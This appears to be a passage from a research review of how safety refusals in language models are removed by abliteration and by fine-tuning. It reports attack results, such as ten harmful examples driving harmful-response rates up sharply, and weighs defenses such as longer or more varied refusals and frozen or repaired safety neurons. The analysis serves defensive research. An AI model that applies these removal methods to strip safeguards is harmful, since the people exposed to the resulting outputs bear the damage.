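A model can therefore lose its refusals and still keep other features relevant to safety. Zhao, Huang and colleagues report that the harmfulness signal remained largely unchanged after models were fine-tuned to accept harmful requests. They used the signal to build a detector for harmful prompts. On prompts that used persuasion to get past Qwen2's refusals, the detector was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content.

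These results do not establish that safety training taught the models to recognize harm. The models could have learned much of this from ordinary text, in which case they keep general knowledge but lose what safety training added. A detector that uses the surviving harmfulness signal could help a company that hosts a model block answers, but it offers little protection against someone who runs the model on their own computer and can leave the detector out.

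Chua and colleagues trained models to activate both directions on harmful requests, so that suppressing one would not be enough to prevent a refusal. This reduced average attack success by a factor of 4.67 in Llama-3.1-8B and 4.75 in Qwen-2.5-7B. They tested only prompt-based attacks and excluded attackers who edit the weights.

### Training refusals that are harder to remove

The refusal direction may be easy to remove partly because refusals are so alike, with many consisting of a short apology and a stock phrase. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) trained three models to refuse at greater length, with a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and an ethical explanation. "Abliteration" is a common name for removing the refusal direction from a model's weights. The next table shows the percentage of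 550 harmful questions that each model refused.

| Model | Original | Original, direction removed | Extended refusals | Extended refusals, direction removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 100 | 20.7 | 100 | 92.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 93.1 | 15.1 | 100 | 90.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 93.8 | 13.6 | 100 | 96.7 |

The team recomputed the direction after retraining and chose the one whose removal reduced refusals most, so an outdated direction does not explain the defense's success. Retraining alone lowered MMLU scores by 0.6 to 1.3 points. Removing the direction afterwards lowered the retrained Llama's score by another 4.6 points and made about a tenth of its answers incoherent, whereas the original Llama lost only 0.7 points and stayed coherent. The retrained Qwen2.5-3B, however, lost only half a point under the same attack.

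The main comparison is between retrained models and the original ones. It doesn't include models given the same amount of extra training on short refusals, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the longer format. Longer refusals can also annoy users, and the neutral overview could contain information a developer would prefer to withhold.

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, suggests why the form of refusals matters. If every refusal in the training data starts with the same token, each example pushes the model's activations in a similar direction. Labunets measures this concentration with the stable rank, which is roughly the number of directions that a set of vectors occupies. For the first tokens of a dataset's refusals, the stable rank is 1 divided by the share of the most common token. It is 1 if all refusals start with the same token, and 8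 if they use eight first tokens equally often.

Labunets trained versions of OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, to refuse the same chemistry questions with between 1 and 16 different openings. Training on more varied openings raised the stable rank of the model's activations, and removing a single direction then stopped fewer refusals. This suggests that part of the weakness comes from how developers word the refusals they train on, which they could change without altering the model's architecture.

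Labunets considers varied refusals unlikely to be a complete defense and did not test removing several directions at once. Abu Shairah's team also removed only one direction from each model. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several directions together worked better than removing one, so both defenses still need to be tested against that stronger attack.

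## Whether sparsity explains why fine-tuning weakens refusals

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, sometimes without anyone intending it. It doesn't require first finding the right weights, neurons or direction, as editing refusals out does. Sparse safety neurons seem to offer an explanation, because if refusals depend on a few percent of a model, further training could damage that part by accident.

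### Harmless data can weaken refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models, OpenAI's hosted GPT-3.5 Turbo and the open-weight Llama-2-7B-Chat, on ordinary data. The data came from Alpaca and Dolly, which contain everyday instructions with helpful answers, and LLaVA-Instruct, which contains questions about images. The team gave each fine-tuned model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows the percentage of answers that received the worst grade.

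| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | GPT-3.5 Turbo, after | Llama-2-7B-Chat, before | Llama-2-7B-Chat, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alpaca | 5.5 | 31.8 | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| Dolly | 4.5 | 23.9 | 0.6 | 12.1 |
| LLaVA-Instruct | not tested | not tested | 0.0 | 18.8 |

Harmful training data weakened refusals far more. Ten harmful examples raised the rate of harmful responses from 1.8% to 88.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 50.0% in Llama-2.

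The damage from harmless data was also uneven. Both models' refusals consistently weakened more for requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for requests in other categories. Damage to one shared refusal mechanism would not obviously produce this pattern. Qi, Zeng and colleagues suggest that the models' safety data or pretraining data may have covered some categories better than others.

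Newer open models have the same weakness. *Fine-Grained Safety Neurons with Training-Free Continual Projection* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports attack success rates of 55% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 25% for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct after fine-tuning on Alpaca. The GPT-3.5 figures are a poor guide to today's hosted models, because Qi, Zeng and colleagues shared their results with OpenAI before publication, and companies that host models can screen customers' training data or change how they train on it.

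### Freezing the safety weights

Wei and colleagues found in pruning experiments that few weights matter only for refusals, and suggested that this sparsity might explain why fine-tuning weakens refusals. In the simplest version of this idea, fine-tuning overwrites those few weights, so freezing them should preserve refusals. The team froze increasing shares of Llama2-7B-chat's weights, starting with those most important for safety, and fine-tuned the rest on harmless examples from Alpaca. The table gives attack success in percent.

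| Weights frozen | After 10 examples | After 50 examples | After 100 examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 53 | 91 | 94 |
| 19% | 40 | 91 | 94 |
| 48% | 34 | 91 | 94 |
| 67% | 23 | 85 | 89 |

With 10 fine-tuning examples, freezing weights helped, but the team had to freeze two-thirds of them to cut attack success by more than half. With 100 examples, freezing made almost no difference. Even the benefit at 10 examples may have little to do with safety, since freezing most of a network slows any kind of change.

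The frozen weights kept the values they had when the model still refused, so overwriting them can't have ended the refusals. But freezing a neuron fixes only its weights $k_i$ and $v_i$. Its activation, $\sigma(k_i\cdot x)$, also depends on the input $x$, which earlier layers can still change.

Suppose a frozen neuron has input weights $(1, 0)$, $\sigma$ leaves positive numbers unchanged, and the model refuses when the activation is above 3. Before fine-tuning, a harmful request reaches the neuron as $x=(5, 2)$, so the activation is 5 and the model refuses. If fine-tuning changes earlier layers so that the same request arrives as $(2, 5)$, the activation drops to 2 and the model complies. An unfrozen component in a later layer could also cancel the neuron's output.

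Wei and colleagues propose that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the original safety mechanism, though the freezing results don't show which ones. Sparsity could still matter even if fine-tuning doesn't destroy the mechanism, because a small mechanism may be easier to bypass than a large one.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase and colleagues (2023) located facts in language models with a method related to activation patching, then edited weights in various layers to change those facts. Where a fact appeared to be stored did not help predict which layer was best to edit. Similarly, knowing which neurons carry safety may not reveal where fine-tuning damages it.

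### Attempts to protect or repair safety neurons

Other teams report more success with safety neurons. Li and Kim (2026), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, propose that safety training mainly teaches a model to choose between fulfilling and refusing a request, and that a few components are enough to make this choice. They report that freezing certain safety-critical components, about 7.5% of the total, let models stay safe while learning new tasks.

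Zhao and colleagues, who define a "neuron" as a row or column of a weight matrix, strengthened safety neurons before fine-tuning. They reasoned that ordinary training is likely to alter any safety neuron that the model also uses for general language. Their method, RSN-Tune, therefore gives extra refusal training only to safety neurons that the model doesn't use for general language.

Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *NLSR*, repaired models after fine-tuning by replacing damaged safety neurons with copies from a safer reference model. Han and colleagues also repaired models after fine-tuning, but they shifted the weights of safety neurons in the direction that safety training had moved the original model. The next table compares the results as percentages, showing either attack success or the share of harmful answers.

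| Study and model | Intervention | Fine-tuning data | Without it | With it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wei and colleagues, Llama2-7B-chat | Froze 67% of weights | 100 harmless instructions | 94 | 89 |
| Zhao and colleagues, Llama2-7B-Chat | Strengthened neurons beforehand | Math problems | 41 | 26 |
| Zhao and colleagues, Mistral-7B | Strengthened neurons beforehand | Math problems | 79 | 41 |
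| Yi and colleagues, Llama3-8B | Replaced neurons afterwards | 1,000 examples, 1% to 30% of them harmful | 61 | 23 |
| Han and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | Corrected neurons afterwards | Alpaca | 55 | 14 |
| Han and colleagues, Qwen-2.5-7B | Corrected neurons afterwards | Alpaca | 25 | 14 |

Zhao's results give the overwriting idea some support. Strengthening all safety neurons, including those with other uses, lowered attack success only to 38% in Llama2 and 72% in Mistral. Strengthening only the neurons without other uses worked better, as one would expect if fine-tuning damages the shared ones. The protection was still partial, which the team attributes to a shortage of such single-use neurons.

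The repairs are weaker evidence about what fine-tuning damages. Yi and colleagues built their reference model by extrapolation:

$$W_e=(1+\beta)W_a-\beta W_0$$

Here $W_0$ is the weights after supervised fine-tuning, $W_a$ is the weights after preference training, and $\beta$ sets how far to move beyond $W_a$ in the direction from $W_0$ to $W_a$. The reference model is meant to be safer than the model that users fine-tuned, so the repair can add safety as well as restore what was lost. It could therefore work even if the damage were elsewhere in the model.

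Only Li and Kim's result conflicts directly with the freezing test. Wei and colleagues froze individual weights, while Li and Kim froze whole units, so the two teams may have frozen different parts of the mechanism. The amount of training could also matter, since most of the protection in Wei's test disappeared as the number of training examples rose from 10 to 50. Running both methods on the same model and data would show whether the disagreement remains.

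The studies are harder to compare because they score answers differently. Wei's team counted refusal phrases and measured 94% attack success after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples. Qi, Zeng and colleagues trained the same model on Alpaca and found that GPT-4 gave only 16.1% of answers its worst grade. Han and colleagues used both kinds of score on a Llama model trained on math problems. SafeLoRA, an older repair method, lowered GPT-4o's average harmfulness grade from 3.95 to 2.18 on a ten-point scale, but keyword-based attack success fell only from 58% to 57%. Fine-tuning can evidently remove a model's usual refusal phrases without making all of its answers harmful.

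All these defenses also work only if whoever does the training cooperates. Yi and colleagues designed theirs for companies that fine-tune models on customers' data. Someone who has downloaded the weights can unfreeze them or skip the repair, so even a perfect version of these methods would not make it harder to remove refusals from an openly released model.

### Four meanings of "shallow"

Researchers often call safety training shallow, but they can mean several things:

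- **Few neurons:** a small share of the model produces the safe behavior.
- **Few tokens:** safety training mainly changes how answers begin.
- **Dataset-specific patterns:** the model has learned to react to features of its training prompts and not to harm in general.
- **A thin change:** safety training alters the model's style of answering and leaves its knowledge and abilities as they were.

A model can be shallow in one way but not in others. For example, a small group of neurons could influence every token of an answer, and a change to the opening words could involve most of the network. Wang's safety neurons are few, but their effect held on datasets that the team had not used to find them, which suggests that they don't just reflect patterns in particular datasets.

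The idea of a thin change comes from the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that alignment mostly affects style. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) provides some evidence for it. The study extracted the part of alignment that amounts to changing a model's choice of words. Fine-tuning then raised the model's rate of harmful responses from 0% to 96%, and adding the extracted part back helped restore safety without more training. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, accepts that some refusal behavior is modular, but not that safety as a whole is a filter added to a finished model.

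### The first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, explain the damage from fine-tuning by where safety training acts in an answer. The probability that a model gives a harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$ is

$$P(h\mid x)=P(h_1\mid x)\times P(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1)$$

where $h_1$ is the first token and $h_{>1}$ is the rest. If safety training pushes the first factor close to zero, the harmful answer becomes very unlikely, even if the second factor stays at 1.

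Ordinary training does little to teach models more than this. People who write example answers don't normally start a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. Once a model reliably opens with a refusal, it rarely produces the harmful openings that further training could penalize.

The team found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the team started the base model's answers with a refusal phrase, the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to as little as 2.1%. The aligned and base models' predictions also differed much more for the first few tokens of a harmful answer than for later ones. Fine-tuning on harmful examples changed those early predictions most, and attack success rose from 1.5% to 87.9% within six training steps.

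This explanation predicts that refusals will survive if the model's early predictions stay the same, whichever weights change. Sparsity doesn't predict that. Qi, Panda and colleagues tested it by penalizing the model during fine-tuning for departing from the aligned model's predictions, strongly for the first five tokens and weakly afterwards. After training on harmful examples, the attack success rate in Llama-2 was 4.6% with the penalty and 88.9% without it. After training on harmless dialogue summaries, the rate was 3.2% with the penalty and 23.4% without it, and the penalized model learned the task almost as well.

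The method did much worse when Yi and colleagues tested it against their own. In their main test, it lowered the share of harmful answers only from 61.1% to 52.7%, and in a test with math problems, the share rose from 53.2% to 95.7%. Their models had learned safety from just 2,000 preference examples, so there may have been less in the early predictions to preserve, though that would not explain the rise.

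Extending safety training to later parts of the answer only partly protects a model from fine-tuning. Qi, Panda and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on examples that start with a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. Fine-tuning on harmless data then weakened the model's safety less, but the model remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data.

Safety behavior's reliance on a few neurons and on the first few tokens may also reflect a single mechanism, if safety neurons work mainly by producing the opening of a refusal. Patching Chen and Wang's safety neurons for only the first five tokens, instead of at every token, would show how much of the effect comes from the opening.

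### Reversion toward pretraining

Ji and colleagues (2025) attribute the weakening to the amount of data used to train each behavior. According to *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), they use compression theory to show that fine-tuning undermines alignment in inverse proportion to dataset size, so models revert toward what they learned in pretraining. Because pretraining uses far more text than safety training, the effects of safety training are much easier to disturb.

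If fine-tuning weakens refusals because models learn them late and from little data, then one model could keep its refusals better than another with equally sparse safety neurons because it had more safety data. Spreading safety over more neurons would not help much by itself. Other behaviors learned this way should be just as easy to lose, however many neurons they depend on.

Yi and colleagues' results fit this pattern. They fine-tuned a safety-trained model and a model without safety training on the same mixtures of data. With 1% harmful examples, the safety-trained model gave harmful answers to 34.2% of test requests, and the other model did so for 70.9%. With 30% harmful examples, the figures were 73.8% and 77.2%, so the safety training made almost no difference. But overwriting could also produce this convergence.

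Fine-tuning on harmful examples does more than return a model to its pretrained state. In Qi, Panda and colleagues' tests, the Llama-2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of requests, but the chat model did so for 88.9% after fine-tuning on harmful examples. Reversion alone should not raise the rate above the base model's, so the chat model must also have learned to comply from the new examples.

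*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a "rebound force" that pulls a model away from its alignment, and finds that this force is stronger when the fine-tuning data are less varied. Sparsity alone does not predict this effect, because it is a property of the model rather than the data.

### Safety without a region of its own

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, question whether safety occupies a separate part of the model. For each of five Llama and Qwen models, they compared the weights before and after alignment and computed the directions in which the weights had changed most. If these directions were specific to safety, harmful fine-tuning should affect them more than useful fine-tuning.

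The team measured this with the share of a fine-tuning update $\Delta$ that lies along the top $k$ directions:

$$\mathcal{E}_k=\frac{\lVert P_k\Delta\rVert^2}{\lVert\Delta\rVert^2}$$

where $P_k$ keeps only the part of the update along those directions. The share was about the same for training on math problems and training on harmful answers. Changes along the top directions had unusually large effects on behavior, but they improved math skill as readily as they increased harmfulness.

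The team then fine-tuned models on a mixture of 80% math problems and 20% harmful examples and removed the part of the update along the alignment directions. Harmfulness and math accuracy fell together. Removing random directions reduced harmfulness at a similar rate but reduced accuracy less sharply.

If safety is this entangled with general learning, protecting it during fine-tuning should make the new task harder to learn. Sparsity instead suggests that a developer could protect a small region and let the rest of the model learn freely. The evidence is mixed. RSN-Tune hardly affected math accuracy, but it only partly protected refusals, and it had few safety neurons without other uses to work with, as one would expect if safety were entangled with general learning.

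Ponkshe's findings seem to conflict with Wei's, possibly because the two teams selected parts of the model differently. Wei's team largely separated safety from general ability by pruning, but it deliberately left out weights that also mattered for ordinary answers. Ponkshe's team took the directions that alignment had changed most. Alignment also teaches models to follow instructions, so those directions need not be specific to safety.

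Ponkshe and colleagues also found that harmful and harmless prompts activate overlapping subspaces. This is compatible with a refusal direction, because two groups of points can occupy the same subspace and still be easy to tell apart. If harmful prompts lie near +1 on a line and harmless ones near −1, both groups span the same line, but the sign separates them. A model can therefore have a clear refusal direction for an attacker to remove, even if it has no separate subspace that a developer could protect during fine-tuning.
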